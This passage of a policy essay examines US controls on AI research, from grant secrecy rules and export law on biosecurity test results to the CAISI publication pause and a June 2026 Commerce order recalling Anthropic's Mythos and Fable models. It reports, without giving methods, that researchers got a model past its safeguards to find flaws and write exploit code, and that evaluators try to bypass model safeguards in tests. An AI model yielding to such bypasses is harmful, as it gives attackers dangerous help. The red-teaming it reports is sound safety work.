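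JASON expected more universities to refuse controlled work and others to find it too expensive, which would shrink the research base in the fields that matter most to defence. Foreign students could not join the projects, though many stay in the country after their degrees. American students on the projects could not discuss their work freely, and fewer experts would be available to review it. The group also doubted that the controls would stop a determined rival state.

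These are mostly predictions, and the study does not count how many universities turned down awards or how many students went elsewhere. Its one cost estimate is based on figures for the University of Oklahoma, where a warehouse-type building for CUI experiments cost about $2 million and an office building secure enough for classified work cost $7 million. JASON put the yearly cost of owning both at $1 million to $2 million, and added $1 million for four security and compliance staff. It concluded that security could roughly double the cost of a research programme with a budget of $1 million to $3 million a year.

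That is probably too high for CUI alone. Most of the construction money went to a building fit for classified work, and a university could spread the cost of both buildings over several programmes. The staff costs are harder to avoid. Even one full-time compliance officer would be a large expense for a small AI group whose only controlled project is a single grant.

### The NSF's response and the Genesis Mission

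The NSF followed much of this advice. In June 2024 it announced a review framework called Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency (TRUST). Staff review researchers' foreign appointments, any failures to disclose them, and foreseeable national security uses of the proposed work. The NSF began with a pilot on quantum research and planned to extend it to other key technologies, including AI. TRUST deals with risks project by project and does not depend on a new CUI category. In July 2024 the NSF committed $67 million over five years to a centre that helps universities assess such risks. It has more recently proposed limiting foreign research partners, which is a blunter approach than TRUST.

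Researchers who want to use the government's data and computers must meet another set of conditions. On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to speed up science with AI. The department is to combine its supercomputers, federal scientific datasets and AI models in one platform, and use the data to train scientific models and AI agents.

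The order instructs the Secretary of Energy to set uniform and stringent rules on data access and cybersecurity for collaborators outside the federal government. These collaborators must comply with classification, privacy and export control requirements, and the department must vet and authorise them before they get access. The order also calls for policies on who owns the resulting inventions and how trade secrets are protected. It leaves the details to the department, so users' obligations depend largely on the agreements they sign.

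The legal doubts about NSF grants are much weaker here because the data comes from the government. If part of a dataset is CUI, the department can require outside users to protect it. It is less clear what users may publish afterwards. A researcher who trains a model on restricted federal data may need permission to release the weights, even if the research is ordinary science that would have been open under a grant.

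### The government's own test results

In June 2026 a dispute began over AI research data that the government itself produces. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of NIST within the U.S. Department of Commerce, tests the most capable AI models, often before their release, under voluntary agreements with the companies. The department assigned it to lead "unclassified evaluations" of abilities that might threaten national security. CAISI had published some of its findings, including evaluations of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026.

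On 9 June *The Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the report, named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. The instruction came amid concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

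President Trump had signed the order, Executive Order 14409, a week earlier. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) describes it as an expanded framework for handling advanced models before public release. Companies may volunteer a model for up to 30 days of classified testing. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says that the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency set up the tests, while Commerce is only consulted. People familiar with the matter told the *Journal* that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

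None of these accounts names a legal authority for the pause or describes the unpublished reports as classified or as CUI. The White House may not have needed a secrecy law, because CAISI belongs to the executive branch, whose leaders can usually decide what an agency publishes unless a statute requires publication. This makes the pause easier to impose than any restriction on a university and harder for an outsider to challenge.

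Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. His office argued in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. Budd supported the NSA's involvement and noted that the order lets the agency's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The Office of Senator Ted Budd (2026) asked only that CAISI be allowed to publish "to the extent possible".

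In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), written on 3 August and released by Senator Adam Schiff's office, five Democratic senators asked what standards and legal powers the administration uses to restrict AI models, what part CAISI plays, and whether independent experts can take part in the testing. They did not raise the pause on publication. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, made the most direct challenge on 13 August by asking the Commerce Secretary to justify blocking CAISI's reports.

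By then CAISI had published at least one more. On 23 July it and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, released the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which was about to publish its weights. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, give the main results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Comparison |
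|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit 41 recent flaws in browser software | 32% | 24% for the previous best open-weight model |
| Flaws on which the model could run any code it liked, the most severe outcome | 0 of 41 | about 20 of 41 for the best closed models |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | step 17 | step 28.5 for the leading American models |
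| Complete attacks on that network | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 or 7 in 10 for the strongest closed models |

The testers also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The comparison is limited because Kimi K3's overall cyber score rests on a single benchmark. The testers also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary users of those models would not get the same performance.

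The assessment shows how publication can be useful. Companies can learn from it how dangerous a freely available model is, and the scores alone give an attacker little help. Woodward and Rogoyski used it to examine whether countries without leading AI companies could rely on open-weight models. The case for secrecy would be much stronger for a report that described a working attack, but officials could remove those details and still publish the scores.

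Khanna complained that CAISI's recent evaluations of Chinese models reportedly left out the models' censorship and propaganda. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had told CAISI to study these topics and publish evaluations "as appropriate", and CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation that September included such tests. Fear of helping hackers would not explain leaving these tests out of the recent evaluations.

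*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported in November that the unit had stopped publishing its research. The government had by then renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the unit's findings, though others think closer ties might bring it more money and influence. The unit has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and has had no permanent director since July. A lack of staff may therefore partly explain why it stopped publishing, along with the June instruction.

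The administration has also withheld the rules for the new tests. It finalised the voluntary framework in August but had still not released it in September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, Cairncross's office then declined to produce key documents.

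## Export controls on the results of AI biosecurity tests

AI companies also test their own models for dangerous abilities, often with help from outside specialists. The government does not own these results and usually has not paid for them, so it can't treat them as controlled unclassified information or tell an agency not to publish them. The export rules can still apply, because they cover certain technical information no matter who funded it. They take effect when someone shares that information with a foreigner, even a colleague in the same office.

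Biosecurity tests are the clearest case, because they try to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes the usual methods. Evaluators ask short questions about weapons-related biology, have the model design pathogen sequences and write matching laboratory protocols, and hold long conversations with it about designing a weapon. They also try to bypass its safeguards. Some of the resulting prompts, answers and reports may contain real technical help. Between June and August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI disclosed that their models often surpassed human experts in biology. Many of the people best qualified to judge the models' answers are Canadian, British or European.

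### How information becomes an export

The Commerce Department runs the EAR through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and the State Department runs the ITAR through its Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC). Both sets of rules control information as well as goods.

The EAR call this information "technology". According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the statute defines technology as information in any form that is necessary to develop, produce or use a product, a piece of software or another technology. Which technology needs a licence depends mainly on the Commerce Control List. *Using Export Controls to Reduce Biorisk* notes that the list includes many dangerous pathogens and the technology for developing or producing them. Bloomfield and colleagues give Nipah virus, the 1918 strain of influenza and the toxin ricin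 as examples. An unpublished protocol for growing Nipah virus would therefore be controlled technology, but a description of the symptoms the virus causes would not.

ITAR controls "technical data". The text of the rule, eCFR's *Technical data*, defines this as information required for the design, production, operation, testing or modification of a "defense article", among other activities. The term also includes information covered by an invention secrecy order, but not the general scientific principles that schools and universities teach. In biology, defence articles are agents designed or modified for military purposes. Natural Nipah virus is not one, but a strain altered to make a better weapon could be.

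Emailing controlled information to another country is an export in the ordinary sense. Both sets of rules also have a deemed export rule, which treats the release of information to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines release to include conversation, written exchanges and visual inspection, so a foreign national's look at a colleague's screen can count as an export. The EAR's deemed export rule applies to technology and source code, but not to object code.

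The two regimes assign people to countries differently. The EAR use the most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, while the ITAR count every country whose citizenship the person holds or has ever held. If a Canadian has given up Chinese citizenship, discussing controlled information with them is an export only to Canada under the EAR, but under the ITAR it is also an export to China, which US policy forbids for military items. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the deemed export rule does not apply to green-card holders or to people with protected status, such as refugees. It mostly affects students, visiting scholars and employees on work visas.

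### Published information and fundamental research

Unclassified technology is no longer subject to the EAR once it is available to the public with no restriction on passing it on. It is enough to post it on an open website, or to send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to a journal with the intention of making it public if accepted. The ITAR has a narrower list of qualifying channels, which Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* gives as bookshops, subscriptions, libraries, patents, open conferences in the United States, and public release in any form after the relevant government department has approved it.

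A company could therefore free an unpublished Nipah protocol from the EAR by posting it publicly, but might need a licence to show it in confidence to one foreign specialist. BIS can still control some encryption software after publication, as well as files that let a computer-controlled machine make a gun. It has no similar rule for biology, and adopting one would raise the free speech questions of the *Bernstein* case.

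The second exclusion, modelled on NSDD-189, covers fundamental research. Under the EAR, both companies and universities can use it if they intend to publish their results and are free to do so. Under the ITAR, it applies only to accredited American institutions of higher learning, so AI companies and nonprofit testing organisations cannot use it.

As JASON warned, universities lose the exclusion if they accept limits on access or publication. According to the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Export Exclusions*, a side deal between the researcher and the sponsor, such as a confidentiality agreement, forfeits it even if the contract contains no such limit. Florida International University's *Controlled Information & Fundamental Research* warns that an unofficial promise or a general requirement to hold a paper "pending review" also forfeits it. The EAR allow researchers to submit work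 voluntarily for US government review before publication without losing the exclusion, as long as they release it in line with the outcome of the review.

Agreements to test AI models can easily conflict with these rules. A company that gives a university team an unreleased model will often want secrecy and a say in what the team publishes, but the research loses the exclusion if the company has a right to approve the paper. The exclusion also covers only the results of research, not controlled technology supplied for it. If the company's confidential answer key explains how to produce a listed toxin, even a team with complete freedom to publish may need a licence to let a foreign student read it.

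### A report for a Canadian colleague

Suppose an American evaluator in Washington tests an unreleased model for an AI company and finds that the model can provide a great deal of information about producing Nipah virus. The evaluator emails a confidential report to a Canadian colleague who is in California on a work visa.

The email never leaves the country, but it is a release to a foreign national and so potentially an export to Canada. The report is confidential and the company has no plan to publish it, so neither exclusion covers the report as a whole. What the evaluator needs then depends on what is in it:

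| Contents of the report | Rules that apply | Canadian colleague | Colleague from outside the Australia Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores, or facts from library books | Neither | No licence | No licence |
| An unpublished method for producing the virus | EAR | Often no licence | Licence, unless an exception applies |
| An unpublished method for turning the virus into a better weapon | ITAR | Authorisation needed | Authorisation needed |

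Export controls don't cover test scores, because nobody can make a virus from them. An evaluator could therefore send a Canadian expert a summary of the scores straight away, but the expert would need to read the model's instructions to judge whether they would work.

The Australia Group is a consortium of 43 members, including most Western allies, that tries to stop the spread of chemical and biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that the EAR allow "certain" biological technologies to be shared with its members without a licence. The evaluator still has to check the relevant entry on the control list, because the rules for allies differ between biological entries. For recipients outside the group, one exception allows sharing with a foreign government agency that works with the United States or an allied government on biodefence or counterproliferation. This exception does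 not allow a company to share the report with its own foreign staff.

Canada gets no such advantage under the ITAR, whose exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia exclude controlled information about biological agents. If the report contains a weaponisation method, the company needs DDTC's authorisation to share that part with anyone the rules treat as foreign. A company whose test covers both production and weaponisation could have to deal with both agencies.

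The EAR also forbid US persons anywhere in the world, including evaluators, to provide unlicensed support that they know "may assist or benefit" the making of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think that getting a model to give dangerous answers for a safety test should not count as such support, but in December 2025 they found no BIS guidance confirming this.

### A month for a licence, weeks for a test

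A first licence can take a month or more at either agency, while competition pushes AI companies to finish their tests within weeks. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, a company must then delay its product, exclude foreign experts and get a worse test, or share the results without a licence and risk a penalty. One round of testing may need several authorisations for different people, and fixing the model's safeguards afterwards can mean sharing the same information again.

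Planning ahead would remove some of the delay. Both agencies can grant authorisations that last several years and let a company share specified information repeatedly with named foreign recipients. These should work well for permanent staff but are less useful for an outside specialist hired to test one model. The company must also describe the information in advance, even though the test is meant to discover what information the model can produce.

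It is unclear how much testing the rules have prevented. Bloomfield and colleagues do not identify a test that a company delayed, narrowed or cancelled because of them. Their main evidence that the rules hinder testing comes from OpenAI. In September 2025 OSTP (2025), the White House science office, asked the public which federal rules were holding back AI. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, replied on 27 October that export licensing was one of the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". Lehane asked BIS and DDTC to issue general authorisations for safety work on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and other sensitive risks, or to confirm that companies did not need them. Companies could then work with vetted foreign staff without a separate licence each time.

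Another reply sent that day suggests that the problem was not yet widely recognised. *Response to AI Regulatory Reform RFI* (Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero, 2025), written for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, is entirely about AI and biology. It criticises delays to federal rules for screening synthetic DNA orders and unclear liability, but does not mention export controls. This omission is only weak evidence against OpenAI's position, because a policy centre does not run a company's tests.

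Bloomfield and colleagues want the agencies first to issue guidance that explains which licences fit a safety test, guarantees a response time and settles the worry about US persons, and then to create narrow exceptions for approved organisations. These organisations might have to use only people from low-risk countries, screen staff, keep records for the government and submit to audits. This proposal is more limited than OpenAI's request, and I expect the agencies to find it easier to accept because they could check afterwards who had received what.

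Neither agency had publicly adopted either proposal by early December 2026. Commerce was working on other export controls. In June it ordered Anthropic to obtain export licences for two of its models. On 19 November its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule on advanced chips and the foreign data centres that rent out their computing power. The rule also formally rescinded the Biden administration's rule on model weights, which BIS had never enforced. The new rule's stated aims do not include making safety tests easier.

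### Are a model's answers exports?

A company might need permission to share its model's output about a virus with one foreign colleague, yet need none to let millions of foreigners get the same information from the model. That would be strange, and whether the law allows it depends on whether a model's answer can be a controlled export.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that a model's output can be subject to export controls, because the definitions of technology and technical data depend on what the information is for, not on whether an engineer or a model produced it. The article reports tests by the Law Reform Institute, where Khawam and Schnabel work. The institute worked with an expert who used to classify items for DDTC, and asked models from four leading American developers plain questions about several categories of military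 equipment. Every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one category. The testers didn't try to get past the models' safeguards, so a determined user could probably get more. But nobody checked the answers by building anything from them, so some may have been wrong.

If such an answer is an export, the article argues that the exporter is the company that runs the model, because the company decides who gets access and what safeguards to install. The user is the recipient. Civil liability under the export rules is strict, meaning that the government does not have to prove intent or carelessness, so a company could be liable even for an answer that a user tricked the model into giving.

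Public information is exempt from export controls, and this exemption covers many of a model's answers because models learn largely from public text. It does not cover all of them, because a model can combine scattered facts into instructions that no source contains, and a private reply to one user does not make those instructions public.

A second objection comes from BIS's past advice. According to Mayer Brown, three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export, as long as no technology or source code passed to the user. Companies have relied on these opinions since. But the opinions concern access to a program, and an engineer who rents software to run a calculation does not receive the technology behind it, while someone who gets a production method from a model has received the method. Commerce's June order to Anthropic went further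 and treated access itself as a release, but did not settle which answers count as exports.

I think the argument that some answers are exports is right under the text of the rules, but applying it to every conversation would be close to impossible. An expert may need hours to classify a single piece of information, and the result depends on the user's nationality and location, which users can lie about. Blocking every answer that might be controlled would ruin the models for ordinary work in aerospace or manufacturing, while Chinese models operated without comparable restrictions. Just Security therefore recommends strict expectations for the most sensitive subjects and looser ones elsewhere. Older "catch-all" controls forbid exports that a person knows will help certain weapons programmes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, would use these controls against some of the threats,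 but they are of limited use when the company does not know who is asking.

Companies have more control over their own staff. Foreign employees may use internal versions of a model that are more capable than the public one and have fewer safeguards, so they could receive answers subject to export controls long before release. Universities and defence contractors already handle similar risks with technology control plans, which combine staff screening, access limits, training and audits. An AI company could also log every internal conversation with the model. With open weights, this supervision ends at publication, when "developers lose control" (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

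Liability for a model's answers also gives companies a reason to test. As a counterpoint to their own complaint, Bloomfield and colleagues note that a company that could be responsible for exporting weapons information to its users ought to want to know what information its model will give them. Ordinary injury law adds another reason. Hopkins and colleagues warn that a developer whose model helped someone build a biological weapon could face negligence claims, especially if it had skipped tests that are standard in the industry. They add that small companies may be unable to afford those tests.

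The incentive is weaker in criminal law, where prosecutors must prove that a violation was wilful. If a company released a model despite a report showing that it gives out controlled information, the report would be useful evidence against the company. A company that never tested its model would have no such report. Strict civil liability reduces this advantage of not testing but doesn't remove it. An exception that protected honest testing, while leaving companies responsible for what they release, would address both problems.

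### The Roth case and the penalties

The best-known prosecution over deemed exports was that of J. Reece Roth, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee and an authority on plasma, or electrically charged gas. He worked on a US Air Force project to control the flight of drones with plasma devices, through a subcontract from a local company. Roth let two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, see ITAR technical data from the project without a licence. In 2006 he also took project documents on a lecture trip to China, although the university's export control officer had warned him about the restrictions.

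In September 2008 a jury in Knoxville convicted Roth of conspiracy, wire fraud and illegal exports, and in July 2009 a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. On appeal, Roth argued that the data were not controlled and that he had not acted wilfully. The Sixth Circuit rejected both arguments in 2011. It held that prosecutors had to show that Roth knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the data were on the Munitions List.

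The maximum criminal penalty under either regime is now 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million for each violation. Under the figures set in 2025, civil penalties can reach about $374,000 per violation under the EAR and $1.27 million under the ITAR, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more. The agencies can also bar a violator from exporting.

No AI safety evaluator is publicly known to have been prosecuted under these rules. Roth carried on after a specific warning. An evaluator who merely misjudges whether a model's answer goes beyond the published literature is unlikely to go to prison, but the employer could still face a civil penalty. The simplest way for a cautious lawyer to avoid that penalty is to keep foreign experts out of the test.

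## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models

The June 2026 order treated access to an AI model as an export. It was the Commerce Department's second attempt to require licenses for the most capable models. The first, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, applied to every company and included a long explanation of the department's reasons, but Commerce never enforced it. Commerce sent the 2026 order as a private letter to Anthropic alone, and Mythos and Fable went offline worldwide within hours.

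### The AI Diffusion Rule

Most of the rule dealt with chips. The rest, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set it out in the Federal Register, added an entry for model weights, 4E091, to the Commerce Control List. A company would need a licence to export a model's unpublished weights if training had taken at least 10²⁶ computational operations. BIS used computation as a rough measure of a model's ability. It did not control smaller models because their weights were already on computers around the world and foreign developers had similar models.

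BIS singled out weights from other research data for practical reasons. A model's architecture and code are often public, or a competent rival can reconstruct them, but training new weights takes thousands of advanced chips and months of work. Someone who holds the weights can also remove the developer's safeguards more easily than someone who can only query the model. Because weights are a file, a single theft could give a terrorist group permanent access to the model.

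BIS meant to refuse licence applications for most countries. However, companies based in the United States or in 18 allies and partners could hold weights in most of the world without a licence if they met security conditions. The new licence requirement also did not apply to deemed exports to those companies' employees, so a Chinese engineer at a Californian AI company could have gone on working with its weights.

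Open weights needed no licence. BIS knew of no open model above the threshold and thought the benefits of open models outweighed their risks "for now", partly because independent researchers use them to study safety. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since there would be little reason to steal them. This exemption was close to the Corson panel's sole-source test, because each time anyone published a stronger open model, American companies could export more of their own closed ones. Because open weights were exempt, a company that couldn't get a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer could have published them to the world instead.

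The rule added no new restrictions on using a model through an app or an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. BIS wanted foreigners to keep using the best American models while the weights stayed in secure places.

Commerce announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and reduced dozens of countries to "second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, told his enforcement staff not to enforce it. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from Congress's audit office, found that Commerce had not carried out the rescission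 and that the rule was still legally in effect. The export rules therefore already contained an unenforced control on weights when officials became alarmed by an AI model in June 2026.

### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite the safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The government learned of the researchers' report.

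A source told Fortune (2026) that on Friday 12 June Anthropic was given 90 minutes to pull its newest model, and that it had heard nothing before then about a national security threat. The formal letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. The letter, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to get an individual licence before exporting or transferring Mythos or Fable to any destination, or to any foreign person "wherever located". This covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees.

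Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Its older models stayed available.

Two days later, more than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals asked the government in an open letter to lift the order and find a new way of assessing AI risk, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. By then, Anthropic's engineers were meeting officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, and to more than 100 American institutions and their foreign employees. The letter did not mention Fable 5, so for four days a foreign researcher at Anthropic could lawfully use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but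 not Fable 5, which was built for the public.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time.

Anthropic also made commitments to the government, some of which continued earlier work. Officials would get earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious bypasses of those safeguards, and computing power for their own tests. They would also see Anthropic's threat intelligence reports before publication, but Anthropic did not give them a veto over the reports. Export law does not generally require this kind of pre-publication sharing.

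### How a letter can bind one company

Commerce acted through an is-informed letter, which notifies a company that it now needs an export licence for a named item. Published regulations already give Commerce the power to send these letters. For example, section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence by notifying a person that a particular export carries an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in a country of concern, such as China or Russia. The letter binds only its recipient, and Commerce does not have to make it public.

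Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment. Those letters usually concerned particular Chinese customers, and a public rule often followed. The June 2026 letter was the first to cover all foreigners.

The letter to Anthropic also cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

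No other department had to approve the letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler told a House hearing in July that an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval, S&P Global (2026) reported. The order was therefore issued without the review in which another department could have asked whether it was too broad.

Kessler's answer is convincing about the letter as a procedure but less convincing about the 2018 Act. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already raised the problem in a letter of 18 June, reproduced in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) from Rep. Liccardo's office. They read the Act as requiring an interagency process and public notice before Commerce identifies an emerging technology, and asked whether Commerce had met those requirements.

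A published rule has to state a threshold that every company can read, and Congress and the courts can examine it. The public might still not have had a say beforehand, because the Act exempts export rules from the usual notice and comment. BIS had used that exemption to issue the Diffusion Rule without prior comment.

Mayer Brown raises several other doubts about the order's legality. Controlled technology must be "required" for developing, producing or using some item, and the letter did not name one. The order also departed from BIS's old advisory opinions on cloud software, which were still on its website. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that at least its sponsors think BIS lacks that authority now. But a pending bill is weaker evidence of what existing law means than BIS's own advice.

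The letter also applied worldwide, requiring a licence even for Canadians and Germans, although the military-intelligence provision concerns particular countries. The government could have argued, as it did in the Diffusion Rule, that a rival might steal or divert a model even from an ally with good export controls. That argument works well for weights, which a thief can copy, but less well for a model on Anthropic's own servers, because a Canadian customer never receives anything that would let someone else run it.

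Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to strike down the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers. The case was still pending when Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June.

### Diversion, and Anthropic's reply

Reuters and Bloomberg both saw the letter but described the government's reason slightly differently. Reuters reported that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models. Bloomberg found no explanation of why the restrictions were necessary. The letter probably stated the legal finding of a diversion risk without the facts behind it, which would make both accounts right. Anthropic said it received no specific details of the national security concern.

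Officials seem to have been worried about both the bypass in Fable 5 and who had access to Mythos 5. According to Semafor, the government thought Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to partners too closely linked to China, including a South Korean telecommunications company. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access with the company. A better classifier would fix the bypass but not the concern about partners, for which the natural remedy is a list of approved partners.

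Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow. According to the company, it involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, and it revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, though it expected that someone eventually would for its own models and everyone else's. It argued that recalling a model over a narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases if the government applied the standard evenly.

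Anthropic later tested the claim on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but it named the models, so others could check. If the results are right, the order failed the Corson panel's sole-source test for the Amazon technique, because a foreign intelligence service could get the same help from a Chinese company.

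The government has a better argument for the order than the Amazon report. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model behind safeguards, and hundreds of millions of people could try to break them. Officials could reasonably decide not to wait for a worse bypass. Fortune (2026) later reported that, in the talks, officials did not accept Anthropic's claim that the jailbreak was simple and maintained that it unlocked dangerous abilities.

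A nationality rule is poorly suited to this danger. The order worked as a recall only because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality and had no other way to comply. If Anthropic had been able to sort them, an American criminal could have kept using the bypass while a German hospital's security team lost access to the model.

Commerce's account of who assessed the risk is also open to question. Asked at the House committee about reports that Amazon's chief executive had warned the White House, Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said the government had evaluated the risk itself, and pointed to CAISI, the department's testing unit, as the place for such work. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

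### What the order covered and what it cost researchers

The letter named only the models, not papers, datasets or test results. Within hours, Anthropic had described the bypass publicly, to foreign as well as American readers. Researchers could publish studies of Fable 5 during those 18 days, but foreign researchers could not use the model to check them.

The order was narrower than the Diffusion Rule in one way, since it covered two models from one company. For those two it went a good deal further:

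| Material or activity | AI Diffusion Rule | Letter of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed weights | Licence at or above 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions | Licence for the two models, for every country |
| Open weights | No licence | Not affected |
| Use through an app or API | No new restriction | Licence for any foreign person |
| Foreign staff of American AI companies | No licence | Licence until 26 June (Mythos 5) or 30 June (Fable 5) |
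| Papers, datasets and test results | Not covered | Not named |

It was less clear whether the order covered a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests that, read broadly, it might require companies to get a licence whenever foreigners see AI outputs remotely. A narrower reading is that BIS was concerned only with these models' offensive abilities. An American scientist who emailed a Fable 5 answer to a colleague in Toronto would have had to guess which reading applied.

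In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) sees the order as part of a wider move from controlling things, such as weights and chips, to controlling who may use an AI system. The weights of Mythos 5 can stay on American servers while people worldwide use its abilities. It is easier to cut off access to a hosted model than to a published file, so researchers who depend on hosted models can lose them in an afternoon.

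Anthropic's foreign employees were the first to lose access to both models, even in the company's offices, just when Anthropic needed people to study the bypass and build a fix. The order also cut off outside security teams. Before the launch, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had spent a total of thousands of hours helping the company and the US government attack Fable 5's safeguards. After 12 June, British testers needed a licence to continue.

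The order applied only to foreign persons, so American government testers, including the National Security Agency, remained legally free to test both models. But any agency that relied on Anthropic's ordinary service would have lost access when everyone else did, and government agencies were among the institutions that regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June.

Foreign defenders waited longer for access, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating it for its international Glasswing partners. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the shutdown had weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and governments in allied countries had lost the models without warning or any contractual remedy. They conclude that a country without its own leading AI company should negotiate guarantees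 of access and keep open-weight models in reserve. The American order was meant to keep a capability from China, but it may push allies towards Chinese models because many of the strongest open models are Chinese.

Some disruption continued after the order ended because the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. People who look for security flaws in order to fix them are the most likely to be affected.

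Any laboratory with foreign members also has a compliance problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that an export-controlled model may sit inside a coding tool or an automated agent, and that some tools switch to the newest model automatically. A foreign student could trigger a deemed export without knowing which model had answered. The firm advises organisations to map which tools call which models, and who uses them. For a university group that changes tools every few months, this map would be tedious to make and would soon be out of date.

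### The voluntary route

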